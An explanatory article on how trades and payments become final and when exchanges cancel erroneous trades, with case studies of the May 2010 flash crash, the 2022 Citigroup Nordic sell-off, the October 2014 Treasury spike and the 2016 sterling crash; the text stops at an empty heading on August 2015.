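# Trade cancellation, market recovery and reversibility: from flash crashes to AI agents

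## How trades and payments become final, and how they are undone

A flash crash is a large, very fast move in market prices that mostly reverses within minutes or hours, with no news to explain it. People who trade during one can sell shares for a small fraction of what the same shares fetch an hour later. Exchanges have sometimes responded by cancelling trades, which means treating an executed trade as if it had never happened (traders call this breaking or busting a trade). US exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, and many people believe flash crashes do little lasting harm because exchanges undo the bad trades.

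That view assumes that somebody can still undo the trades. After two parties agree on a price, a trade goes through several stages, and fewer people can stop it at each one, until nobody can take back the shares or the money. Currency trades, bank transfers, blockchain payments and purchases by AI agents (AI systems that act on someone's behalf) also become final, but at different points.

### From order to finality

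Suppose an investor tells her broker to sell 100 shares of a US company. The broker sends the order to an exchange. Until the exchange's computers match it with an order to buy, it is only an offer, and she or the broker can withdraw it. The match is called execution. It creates a trade that neither side can back out of alone, although no shares or money have moved yet.

The exchange can still review and cancel a trade for a limited time after execution. In a 2009 filing published by the SEC (the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US markets regulator), Nasdaq proposed that requests for a review reach it within 30 minutes of execution. The trade would come off the consolidated tape, the public record of US share trades, if both parties agreed to cancel a mistake or if Nasdaq ruled the trade "clearly erroneous", and only after any appeal had ended. Nasdaq's rule text generally allowed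 another 30 minutes to notify the other party, so a buyer could go most of an hour before learning that the trade was in doubt.

Meanwhile, the trade has gone to the clearing house. For US shares, this is the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), a central counterparty, which becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. According to its *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026), NSCC receives trades from over 50 venues a day and guarantees an exchange trade once it has validated the details. Its parent company, DTCC, explains that from then on the trade will complete even if one of the firms defaults.

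NSCC then nets the trades. It adds up everything that each member firm has bought and sold in a given share and leaves the firm with one amount to deliver or receive. On an average day in 2020, by DTCC's figures, netting reduced $1.77 trillion of trades to just under $38 billion of final settlement. The investor's 100 shares are now counted in her broker's total, so her sale has no separate delivery that could be stopped.

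Shares and money usually change hands one business day after the trade, in a step called settlement. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps the accounts in which firms hold their shares. According to DTC's parent company, DTCC, DTC moves the shares from the selling firm's account to that of the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), and from there to the buying firm's. At the end of the day, each firm's bank pays or receives one net sum through its account at the Federal Reserve.

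Finality is the point after which the sender, the system operator or an insolvency official can no longer revoke a transfer. It can come at different times for the two sides. NSCC treats a delivery as final for the selling firm once the shares have moved from that firm's account to NSCC's. For the buying firm, it becomes final later, generally when it is clear that NSCC has been paid, and NSCC owns the shares until then. This is a version of delivery versus payment, one of several ways to link two transfers so that neither party hands over its side without receiving the other.

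Some deliveries go from firm to firm without passing through NSCC's netting. With certain exceptions, the receiving firm can also review and reject these deliveries before DTC processes them, according to DTC's *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026). If the receiving firm passes the securities on during the day, the delivery it received normally becomes irrevocable. DTC permits no reversals after end-of-day settlement.

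If an investor finds out on Thursday that Monday's sale was a mistake, she can buy the shares again or try to recover her loss in court, but nobody can reverse the transfer. Payment systems vary widely in when a payment becomes final. A bank transfer can be final within seconds, while a card payment can be reversed weeks later, and both arrangements cost somebody money.

### Three ways to put a mistake right

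Suppose a broker's faulty program sells a client's 100 shares for $5 each during a crash, when they were trading at $50 a minute earlier. The buyer has paid $500 for shares that had been worth $5,000.

Reversal restores the earlier state. The exchange cancels the trade, the client has 100 shares again and the buyer has $500 again.

Compensation leaves the trade alone and pays for the loss. The buyer keeps the bargain, and the broker pays the client $4,500.

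A compensating action is a new transaction that offsets an earlier one nobody can erase. For example, a broker that sold a client's 100 shares at $5 during a crash might buy 100 shares at $48 after the recovery. The client then holds the same number of shares as that morning, but both trades stay on the record and someone bears a $4,300 loss.

In a repo, one party sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later, often the next day. ICMA's *Best practice recommendations for error trade cancellations* (2024), from the trade association for international bond markets, rule out cancelling a repo that settles on the day of the trade, because cancellation has to come before the purchase date. The parties have to agree an equal and opposite trade instead. Even when there is time to cancel, ICMA prefers that the party that made the error trade out of the position immediately, because the other party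 may unexpectedly have to replace a cancelled trade at a worse price.

A payment made after a trading error is not always compensation. If a bank agreed one price with a client and entered another in its books, correcting the entry only gives the client the trade as agreed. FMSB's *Secondary Market Trading Error Compensation* (2018), a draft standard from an industry body, makes this distinction. Real compensation should be identifiable as such, and the final standard recommends a direct payment or a change in the broker's fee, according to Finextra's *Standards body publishes trader error compensation recommendations*. It also warns against wash trades, which are sham deals that move money between two parties while giving everyone else a false idea of price and volume.

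### What "healed" can mean

People who say that a market healed after a crash may mean any of four things:

- Prices went back to roughly where they had been.
- Traders who sold absurdly low or bought absurdly high got their money or their shares back.
- The firms that took losses stayed solvent.
- People kept trading afterwards.

Cancelling trades can affect traders' losses, prices, firms' solvency and people's willingness to keep trading. Evidence about one of these effects is weak evidence about the others, so each needs its own test. Cancellation directly changes traders' losses. It has much less to do with prices, because prices in a flash crash mostly recover within minutes or hours, often before an exchange has ruled on any trades. If cancellation helps prices at all, it must do so by changing what traders expect, but those expectations may well make the fall worse. Buyers who suspect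 that the exchange will cancel their cheap purchases have less reason to buy during the fall, and it takes buying to stop the fall. Cancellation can save the firm that made the mistake from insolvency while imposing a loss on a firm that made no mistake. Whether people keep trading presumably depends on which of those two positions they think they might be in next time.

### What a cancellation needs

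Exchanges can cancel trades because of a few facts about exchanges, and these facts do not hold everywhere.

Both sides accept the exchange's authority before they trade. CME Group runs the big Chicago futures exchanges, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Its Rule 588 lets its control centre cancel or reprice trades in its "absolute and sole discretion", and the centre's decisions are final. *Real-time market monitoring*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires US futures exchanges to have this power and clear, fair and public standards for using it.

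Somebody must also know who the two parties are, though the parties need not know each other's identity. ICMA advises anonymous platforms with a central counterparty to withhold the name of a firm that asks for a cancellation, since the operator can pass the request to the other party.

The request has to arrive well before finality. CME allows eight minutes from execution and accepts requests only by telephone.

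There must also be a reference price that shows the error. Under an older Nasdaq guide, asserting a mistake may not be enough, and the main test is how far the trade price was from a reference price. *Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator, sets that distance at 30% for events that affect twenty or more securities within five minutes. CME's staff estimate a fair value from whatever is available, such as the last trade, the same contract in a different month, or a related product on another market. This works best when only one contract is mispriced. When the whole market plunges, related prices fall too, and it becomes harder to tell which price was the mistake.

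The last condition, that few later transactions depend on the trade, is the hardest to meet in a crash. The buyer who got 100 shares at $5, for example, might have sold them ten minutes later at $40. If the exchange then cancels his purchase but lets his sale stand, he gets his $500 back but owes 100 shares. Buying them at $50 each costs him $5,000, and he received only $4,000 for the sale, so he loses $1,000 because of someone else's error.

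CME Group's *Amendments to CME/CBOT/NYMEX Rules 588, 600, 621 and 622* (2009) cited this problem as the reason for switching from cancelling mistaken futures trades to adjusting their prices. The innocent party keeps its position, but at a less favorable price. The amendments also removed a $500,000 cap on the liability of the party in error, arguing that the innocent party's exposure was unlimited too. The party in error is now liable for the realized losses of everyone whose trades the exchange cancels or reprices, provided they took reasonable steps to limit those losses, and also pays a $1,000 fee.

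Some dependent trades happen automatically. A stop order, for example, is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, so a single false price can trigger a series of real sales. According to *FIA issues best-practice error trade recommendations*, an article on the news site Risk.net, the Futures Industry Association wanted exchanges to say in advance which of these trades they would cancel along with the original error. Large errors give the strongest reason to cancel, but they also leave the most trades to reverse. FINRA recognises in its rule that an event across many shares may affect so many trades that the market needs immediate finality.

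### False prices against certain trades

IOSCO's *Policies on Error Trades* (2005) is the fullest discussion of the choice exchanges face here. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, drew on 28 survey responses, nearly all from exchanges, for this consultation report. The report defines an error trade as one executed in error through a user's action or a system malfunction.

The first reason to cancel a mistaken trade is that other people treat its price as real. On 14 May 2001, near the end of the closing auction, a dealer in London who apparently meant to enter about £3 million of share orders entered nearly £300 million. Several thousand trades resulted, and the FTSE 100 index fell by almost 2.5% during the auction. The longer a false price stands, the more traders act on it and the more stop orders it triggers. Funds may also value their holdings at that price, and brokers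 may demand more collateral.

IOSCO weighed the case for cancelling trades against the need for trade certainty. A firm that buys in one market often sells in another to hedge, and it can only do so sensibly if it knows the purchase will stand. IOSCO warned that vague cancellation rules may lead traders to behave in ways that add to volatility while the mistaken trades are still moving prices. Brokers may also charge more to cover the uncertainty. Announcing that a trade is under review could trigger stop orders, but staying silent leaves some people better informed than others. IOSCO said data on how such notices affect prices would be useful, but it did not provide any.

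The report left each exchange to decide how much weight to give the two aims and then publish predictable rules. This can look like a way to avoid disagreement, but the exchanges in the survey traded different things under different rules, and the report has no outcome data to show that one policy worked better than another.

Most futures exchanges had settled on a compromise called the no-bust range, a band around the prevailing price within which a trade stands even if it was a mistake. In one case described by IOSCO, a small-sized Dow Jones index future at the Chicago Board of Trade dropped from 9058 to 8474 on 3 July 2003. The exchange applied a range of 40 points and invalidated trades made below 9018 over about two minutes.

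CME's later method makes that cutoff less abrupt by moving the price of a trade outside the range to the edge of the range. With the same numbers, and taking 9058 as fair value, the buyer at 8474 would have held a contract at 9018, and the seller would have lost 40 points instead of 584. The exchange can still cancel trades when an error involves many parties or prices. CME Group's *Revisions to Rules 587, 588 and 622* (2010) renamed the band the "non-reviewable range", because by then the exchange was mostly not cancelling trades.

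Inside the band the rules can be strict. A 2002 bulletin from the BrokerTec Futures Exchange set the range at 18 ticks (a tick is the smallest step a price can take). A trade within that range stood even if both parties wanted to cancel it, and an error in the quantity was not grounds for cancellation. Other traders have seen the price and may have acted on it, and if two friendly firms could cancel at will, they could publish a false price and then withdraw it. ICMA gives possible manipulation as one of its reasons for keeping cancellations rare.

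Some exchanges go further and ordinarily refuse to cancel any erroneous trade. IOSCO says they do this to give everyone else certainty and to teach the firm that erred to be more careful. The policy also reflects a suspicion, which seems fair, that a firm able to cancel its mistakes will claim more of them when the market has moved against it. An exchange with good price limits may also need cancellation less, because the limits prevent the worst trades from executing.

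US share markets have moved a long way from cancelling erroneous trades afterwards towards blocking them in advance. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges introduced price bands, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, which block trades too far from a share's recent price. The SEC later recounted that two commenters had asked at the time for trades inside the bands to be presumed safe from review. The SEC (2022) approved a similar rule for the exchange Cboe BZX, which replaces clearly erroneous review with the bands during regular hours, except in limited circumstances. MIAX Pearl Equities (2022), another share exchange, told its members that trades within the bands would stand, with exceptions that include shares the bands do not cover, times when no bands are available, and certain faults in an exchange's own systems.

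## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because investors worried about Greek government debt. By 2:00 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, had lost 161 points, or about 1.5%. Within the next hour it lost several times that amount and regained most of that loss. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

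### The fall and the rebound

At about 2:32, a large investor began selling E-mini S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 share index that trade at CME in Chicago. Over about 20 minutes, the investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to hedge shares it owned. Regulators did not name the investor, but press reports widely identified it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, according to *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* in the trade publication FOW. CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), told the Senate that about 1.6 million E-mini S&P 500 contracts traded between 2:00 and 3:00.

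CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which staff of the US futures and securities regulators published twelve days after the crash, describes the seconds around the low point. The E-mini fell from 1,113 at 2:40 to 1,056 by 2:45. At 2:45:27, several participants sold 1,100 contracts within half a second, and the price dropped by 12.75 points. The gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. CME's system then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price began to recover.

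Share prices began to recover a little later. According to *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, by the SEC's chairman (Schapiro, 2010), the Dow fell 573 points in five minutes to reach its low at 2:47 p.m., 9.16% below the previous day's close. It then gained 543 points in about a minute and a half and finished the day down 3.2%.

Officials from the share exchanges agreed on which trades to cancel only as the market closed, more than an hour after the rebound, and several options exchanges cancelled trades the next day. The cancellations therefore cannot have caused the rebound. This is even clearer for futures, which rebounded before shares did. CME Group reported that none of its stock index futures trades had been cancelled or disputed. Traders may still have bought, or held back from buying, because of what they expected exchanges to do later.

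The price recovered even though the big sellers were still selling. Between 2:30 and 2:45, the ten largest net sellers of the E-mini sold 72,186 more contracts than they bought. Between 2:46 and 3:00, while the price was rising, the ten largest sold 67,544 more than they bought. The ten largest net buyers bought slightly less in the second period than in the first. The recovery presumably came from a change in the price at which everybody else was willing to trade.

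*The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-mini by Andrei Kirilenko and co-authors, is consistent with this account. The researchers used audit-trail data to sort traders by behaviour. They found a large but short-lived imbalance between "fundamental" sellers and buyers, who were reducing or building up a position rather than trading in and out. Opportunistic traders took on the difference at a much lower price than before. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in large volumes but hold little at any time, traded much as they had on the three previous days, and the researchers concluded that they did not cause the crash.

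Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later found that the data were consistent with a large sale hitting an already unsettled market. US authorities had accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash with fake orders, but the three researchers thought it highly unlikely that he had caused it.

If Kirilenko and his co-authors are right, buyers ended the fall because prices were low enough to compensate them for the risk. Those who bought futures kept their purchases, but some who bought shares and funds had their trades cancelled.

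### What the exchanges cancelled

The exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. The CFTC and SEC staff counted 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities, 227 of which were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which typically hold a basket of shares and trade on an exchange like a single share. At 2:40 prices, the shares in the cancelled trades were worth $212.4 million.

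Exchanges cancelled 18,251 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00, about 0.25% of the 7.3 million trades in those twenty minutes. Only 12 companies in the S&P 500 had any trades cancelled, and none in the Dow did, so the Dow's rebound is not evidence that cancellation works.

The worst prices mostly came from a second breakdown, in individual shares and funds, which began as the E-mini's fall was ending. Only 91 of the cancelled trades took place between 2:40 and 2:45, when the E-mini did most of its falling. Another 11,446 came in the next five minutes, and 6,714 between 2:50 and 3:00, after the Dow had regained much of its loss. The Vanguard Total Stock Market fund, which tracks the whole US share market, followed that market down and most of the way back up. Then the bids for it suddenly collapsed, and at 2:55:32 it traded at 15 cents.

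Cancelling trades probably did little to keep the financial system solvent either. The clearing house for US shares finished late that night because exchanges had cancelled so many trades, but on Friday morning every member met its higher collateral requirement on time. At CME's clearing house, the firms that had lost money that day paid about $4.07 billion to the firms that had gained, also on time. $212 million spread over many firms is small by comparison, though a small broker might still have failed if one very large sale at a penny had been left to stand.

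### How a share sold for one cent

Exchanges required market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day, to keep displaying both a buying and a selling price. A market maker that did not want to trade could comply by offering to buy at one cent. Traders call this a stub quote, and nobody expected a trade at that price.

Many investors, however, had placed market orders, instructions to sell at the best price available, however low. Others had placed stop orders, which turned into market orders once the price fell far enough. When real buyers ran out, the best remaining offer to buy was at one cent, and the exchange's computers matched the sell orders with it.

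Accenture, a consulting company, is the best-known example. At 2:47:47, the highest bid for its shares was about $30. Seven seconds later it was one cent, and within the same second some shares sold at that price and others for more than $30. The price recovered completely within seconds. Shares in Sotheby's, the auction house, jumped instead, trading at almost $100,000 each at 2:57:08, presumably against a stub sell quote.

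Between 2:40 and 3:00, 7,267 of the cancelled trades were at five cents or less. These cancellations are the easiest to defend. A market maker that bids one cent to satisfy a rule has not decided to buy the share, so it loses only a windfall when the exchange cancels the purchase. It is harder to defend cancelling the purchase of a trader who deliberately bought a fund at $15 because it ought to cost $47.

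Much of the relief from the trade cancellations seems to have gone to professional firms, not just small investors. Short sales, in which someone sells borrowed shares, made up about 70% of the trades at five cents or less between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% in the next five minutes. Market makers routinely sell short, so these figures do not show that speculators were driving prices down.

### The 60% cut-off

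The exchanges chose the 60% cut-off after they had seen the damage. For more common errors, involving one or a few securities, they typically used a cut-off of 10% to 20%. A trader thinking of buying a share at a 30% discount at 2:47 might therefore reasonably have expected the exchange to cancel the purchase, but it stood.

When hundreds of securities are involved, a high cut-off lets more purchases stand for buyers who have already resold or hedged them, but it also leaves more sellers with losses. Procter & Gamble, a Dow company, fell to $39.37, 36% below its 2:40 price. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at the low received about $22,300 less than the shares had been worth a few minutes earlier, and the sale stood. Under the usual cut-off, the exchange would probably have cancelled it.

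ETFs show how many sellers were in that position. These are the trades in ETFs between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices more than 10% below the 2:40 price, using the staff's figures:

| Price compared with 2:40 | Trades | Shares | Under the 60% rule |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 10–30% lower | 17,321 | 5.1 million | Stood |
| 30–60% lower | 4,340 | 1.4 million | Stood |
| 60–90% lower | 2,038 | 0.7 million | Cancelled |
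| 90–100% lower | 9,042 | 3.3 million | Cancelled |

The number of these trades that stood was almost twice the number that qualified for cancellation. By a rough estimate, the sellers whose trades stood received $64 million less than their shares had been worth at 2:40, although they would have lost some of that anyway because the whole market was down.

The unluckiest sellers were those whose prices fell just short of the 60% cutoff for cancellation. Sellers in 1,148 ETF trades received 50% to 60% less than the 2:40 price. If a fund had been worth $50 at 2:40, someone who sold at $20.01 lost almost $30 a share, while someone who sold at $19.99 got the shares back. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* also noted that exchanges let many more trades stand at depressed prices than they cancelled.

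### The trader left with half a trade

Cancelling a trade also affects the buyer, who may have relied on it. Suppose an ETF cost $50 at 2:40. By 2:47 the shares it holds have fallen slightly, to $47 per fund share, but panicked selling has pushed the fund's own price down to $15. A trader buys 10,000 fund shares for $150,000 and, to avoid betting on the market's direction, sells index futures worth $470,000. If the fund's price returns to the value of its holdings, she makes $32 a share, or $320,000, whichever way the market moves.

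By the close, the market has risen and the fund is worth $49. She has gained $340,000 on the fund and lost $20,000 on the futures. The exchanges then cancel her purchase, because $15 is 70% below the 2:40 price. She gets her $150,000 back, but the futures sale stands.

Her profit of $320,000 has become a loss of $20,000, and she still has a futures position that will lose more if the market opens higher the next morning. If she had paid a higher price for the fund, $21, the purchase would have stood and she would have made $260,000. She had no way of knowing where the cancellation threshold would be set.

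A similar thing reportedly happened at Nasdaq in December 2003. A contributor to the technology forum Slashdot wrote in *Computer Glitch Causes Havoc and Losses on Nasdaq* (2003) that an erroneous order let people buy a share cheaply, and that they then used options to commit to selling it at a higher price. After the cheap purchases were cancelled, they had to buy the share again at a higher price to meet that commitment. A forum post is weak evidence about the size of the losses, but the mechanism is the same as in the example.

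### Did fear of cancellation keep buyers away?

Traders worried at the time that exchanges might break their trades. After many firms' systems shut down automatically, people had to decide whether to start trading again. According to FOW, they told the regulators that they had considered this risk, as well as whether the prices came from faulty data, how close they were to their risk limits and how much they had made or lost that day.

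In the example, the trader would gain $32 a share if her purchase stands and lose $2 if it is cancelled. On average she comes out ahead unless the chance of cancellation is above about 94%, so only near-certain cancellation should deter her from buying at $15.

Now suppose she considers buying earlier in the fall, at $42. She would gain only $5 a share, so a 71% chance of cancellation is enough to deter her. Her price is 16% below the 2:40 price, in the range where exchanges usually set the cutoff for cancelling trades, so it is especially hard to predict whether they would cancel hers. Buyers at $42 could also stop the fund from reaching $15. Uncertainty about cancellation probably does most of its harm by deterring people from buying at moderate discounts.

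The simple calculation understates the risk in two ways. First, a firm that has bought fifty collapsed funds may have all fifty purchases cancelled at once and still hold all fifty hedges. Second, an exchange is more likely to treat a low price as an error if the price quickly recovers, which is when the hedges lose money. If the price stays low, it starts to look real and the trade will probably stand. The buyer may therefore be more likely to lose a trade that would have made money than one that would not.

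CME had described related problems years before. Its patent *System and method for controlling markets during a stop loss trigger* says that traders who bought at the bottom may not spend their gains on new trades while a decision is pending. *Controlling implied markets during a stop loss trigger*, a related patent, adds that others may have to leave the market to avoid an unexpected demand for collateral. CME had a reason to stress the problem because it was presenting its own solution, but both points seem right.

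There is also a good argument for cancelling trades. An investor who knows that the exchange will undo a sale at a penny has less reason to withdraw her orders or sell early in a panic. A broker can keep passing on customers' orders without fearing that a single bad one will ruin it. People who believe that the exchange will correct absurd prices may be more willing to trade the next day. Cancellation works best if everyone knows the rule beforehand and it covers only prices at which hardly anyone would knowingly sell. One-cent trades fit that description much better than purchases at a 30% discount.

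One comparison gives the fear argument some support. CME Group reported that, at the height of the crash, the E-mini's trading range was as little as 20% of that of the SPDR, a large ETF that tracks the same index. Futures traders could rely on CME's published no-bust range. But the E-mini also had its automatic pause and traded on a single exchange, and CME was writing about its own market. CME also pointed out that its trades had all settled by 10 May, while many share trades had not. This comparison is less fair because US share trades then took three business days to settle, so these were not due until 11 May.

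Fear of cancellation probably made some of the falls worse, but it does not explain the one-cent trades well. A buyer who was watching Accenture and worried about cancellation could still have bid $1, risking almost nothing, and might have made $30 or more a share. Nobody did so for several seconds, which suggests that potential buyers had switched off their systems or could not react in time.

### CME's five-second pause

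The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had started looking for an alternative to mass cancellation seven years earlier. In July 2003, it reportedly voided some 600 trades, and the Chicago Board of Trade, then a separate exchange, cancelled trades in its small-sized Dow future. On 25 July, CME filed a provisional patent application for a system to limit sudden price spikes, and it filed a full application in November. The dates and subject of the applications suggest that the cancellations prompted the work.

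The system deals with chains of stop orders, in which each batch of sales pushes the price down far enough to trigger the next. In the version Farrell, Krause and Chadid described in the November 2003 application, the computer calculates the price at which the waiting orders would trade. If that price is outside a set range, the computer delays matching the orders until the price returns to the range or a maximum time runs out. The delay gives other people time to submit orders.

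By 2010 the range for the E-mini was six points in either direction, and the pause lasted five seconds, with another five if the price was still outside the range. On 6 May, enough orders arrived in the first five seconds for trading to restart within six points of the last price.

A trading pause takes effect before a bad trade happens, so no trade has to be cancelled and nobody is left with a hedge for something they no longer own. CME paused trading in stock index futures 29 times from 2007 to 6 May 2010, including 18 times in 2008.

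It is harder to tell whether the pause ended the crash. The E-mini's price started rising immediately afterwards, which suggests that it did, but the Dow kept falling for more than a minute. Several of the most active futures traders also left the market within seconds of the pause and came back only later, so the pause did not reassure everyone.

The pause also affected CME's cancellation rules. In a rule filing, CME cut the no-bust range for Dow futures from 250 points to 60, on the grounds that the pause helped to prevent price spikes. The narrower range exposes more trades to cancellation, but if chains of stop orders rarely carry the price far, a trade 100 points away is more likely to be a mistake.

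The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also slowed trading in shares whose prices moved sharply, and it had no cancelled trades on 6 May. This is weaker evidence for slowing trading than it seems, because nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the NYSE. Some people also argued that the NYSE's slowdown worsened the crash by sending sell orders to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers.

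### Fixed cut-offs and price bands

After the crash, regulators and exchanges tried to make cancellation more predictable and less necessary. In June 2010, exchanges began to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved by 10% within five minutes. In September, the SEC approved fixed cut-offs for cancelling trades during regular hours:

- For an event involving fewer than five securities, the cut-off was 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones.
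- For five to nineteen securities, it was 10%.
- For twenty or more, it was 30%.

A ban on stub quotes took effect in December. It required market makers to keep their quotes within a set percentage of the best price on the market (8% for most large companies).

With a 30% cut-off on 6 May, the exchanges would also have cancelled the Procter & Gamble sales at $39.37 and the 4,340 ETF trades at prices 30% to 60% below the 2:40 price, so more buyers would have lost their purchases. The main improvement is that traders would have known the cut-off in advance. The trader in the example could have known that the exchanges would probably cancel a purchase below $35, and bid $36 instead.

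A fixed cutoff for cancelling trades still treats two nearly identical trades very differently if they fall on opposite sides of it. The Limit Up-Limit Down bands, which exchanges began to introduce in April 2013, largely avoid that problem. Each band extends above and below a share's average price over the previous five minutes, by 5% for most large companies and many ETFs and by 10% for most other shares above $3. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

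For almost a decade, exchanges could still cancel some trades that the bands had allowed. The 2022 rules ended most of these cancellations and remain the basis of the system in 2026. The bands do not operate before 9:30 a.m. or after 4:00 p.m., so exchanges still review trades made at those times based on how far the price was from a reference price. During regular hours, a trader who buys a falling fund and sells futures against it can now be fairly confident that both trades will stand.

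## Flash crashes in which the trades stood, 2014 to 2022

The cancellations of May 2010 came too late to cause the rebound, though traders may have stayed calmer because they expected trades to be cancelled. If prices also recovered after flash crashes in which almost every trade stood, then markets can recover without cancellation.

Four events between 2014 and 2022 can serve as a comparison group, but some are better evidence than others. The clearest are a crash in Nordic shares in 2022 and a sudden jump in US government bonds in 2014. Sterling's crash in 2016 is less clear because dealers disagreed afterwards about how low the price had gone. It is also unclear how many trades in US shares the exchanges cancelled in August 2015.

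### Nordic shares, 2 May 2022

On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value of the sale in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600. The trader typed 58 million into the second box, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

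The Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates large UK banks and investment firms, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that Citigroup's system produced 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time. The trader clicked past them. About $196 billion of orders reached Citigroup's trading algorithm, which splits large orders into small ones, and it began to sell at 8:56. At 9:07 the trader noticed an unexpected and fast-growing $800 million bet on falling prices, and at 9:10:30 cancelled the orders still running. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges across Europe.

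The OMX Stockholm 30, an index of large Swedish companies, fell by as much as 8% in five minutes and quickly regained most of the loss, according to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. It closed down 1.9% (Fortune, 2022). Bloomberg places the fall before 9:00 in London, so Citigroup's algorithm apparently kept selling for another ten minutes after the steepest part of the fall, much as the largest E-mini sellers had in 2010.

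Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, let the trades there stand. It reasoned that a market participant had caused the fall and that Nasdaq's own systems had worked normally.

Nasdaq made the opposite decision in 2025, when a technical fault stopped its Nordic exchanges from sending out information about orders. It cancelled every trade in shares and share derivatives made in Stockholm, Helsinki and Iceland from 5:00:08 p.m., according to Markets Media's *Nasdaq Nordic Cancels Equity, ETP & Equity Derivatives Trades* (2025). Although this was not a flash crash, it helps to explain the 2022 decision. The exchange's own fault kept traders from seeing the market properly in 2025, whereas in 2022 they could see it, and those who bought from Citigroup had done nothing wrong.

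Citigroup lost $48 million, according to *All fingers and thumbs*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. That is about 3.4 cents for every dollar of shares it sold by mistake. The regulator also fined it £33.9 million for weak controls. Other sellers, who had made no typing error, lost money too. John Plassard of the Swiss bank Mirabaud told Bloomberg that the real problem was all the algorithms and stop orders that the mistake had triggered. Nobody seems to have added up the other sellers' losses.

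### US Treasuries, 15 October 2014

On 15 October 2014 the prices of Treasuries, the US government's bonds, rose sharply and then fell back, so the people who lost money were buyers.

Traders usually follow a bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys at the current price and keeps the bond until it matures. The yield falls when the price rises. The 10-year yield fell from 2.02% at 9:33 a.m. to 1.86% about six minutes later, and was back at 1.99% five minutes after that. The drop of 0.16 percentage points meant that the bond's price rose by roughly 1.4%. Someone who bought $100 million of bonds at the highest price would have been down more than $1 million five minutes later.

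That purchase would have stood. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a report by staff from five US agencies, found that neither the futures exchange nor the main electronic platforms for trading between dealers cancelled or repriced any trades. The price recovered without a break in trading, as the platforms for the bonds themselves had no automatic pauses at the time.

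The market was under strain. The volume of orders waiting to trade in the 10-year bond was about a fifth of its usual level. For a while, banks offered almost no bonds for sale. Fast firms trading their own money also offered smaller amounts, but they kept their buying and selling prices close together and went on trading.

It is hard to say who lost money. No group of firms changed its overall position much during those twelve minutes, so the losses may have been spread over many firms that bought and sold several times. The staff's data also leave out trades between dealers and their customers.

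### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Just after midnight in London, the pound fell by nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds. Most of the fall reversed within ten minutes, according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), a summary of Bank of England research.

The three researchers estimated from past trading that the number of sell orders should have lowered the pound by between 1.03% and 2.87%. The pound fell 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, which fits that estimate. Then buy orders almost vanished. Most of the crash therefore seems to have come from a lack of buyers, and it could end as soon as enough of them returned.

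Currencies have no central exchange. Dealers, mostly banks, trade directly with customers and with each other, so nobody could cancel trades across the whole market. A single platform could cancel its own trades, though. Thomson Reuters cancelled one trade priced far from the others, which raised the pound's low on its charts from $1.1378 to $1.1491, according to IBTimes UK's *Pound hit by 'flash crash' in Asia before limping back up* (2016).

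A group of banks also wanted to treat $1.18 as the lowest price of the night, although some trades had taken place more than 4% below that, according to *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion*, an article on Risk.net. This was a less obvious way to undo trades, because many customers leave orders that take effect only at a certain price, and the official low helps determine whether that price was reached.

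Suppose a company holds £1 million and has told its bank to sell if the pound falls to $1.17. If the pound fell to $1.15, the bank may have sold at about that price, leaving the company with $1.15 million for pounds that were soon worth $1.24 million again. If the banks agree that the pound never fell below $1.18, the order was never triggered and the company keeps its pounds. A customer who had left an order to buy at $1.17 would then lose a bargain, because that order was never triggered either. How many customers the choice of $1.18 affected is unclear, so "the trades stood" is only roughly true of sterling.

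The losers included ordinary companies such as Sports Direct, a British retailer, which lost £15 million, or around 5% of its net profit, according to BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound*. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said that no systemically important institution had suffered material losses, according to CTMfile's *Pound’s ‘flash crash’ blamed on ‘range of factors’*.

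People also kept trading. Noss and his colleagues found higher volumes than usual the next day, with slightly higher trading costs. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, was more cautious. In *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), it warned that flash events could undermine confidence in markets even if each one passes quickly.

### US shares and funds, 24 August 2015

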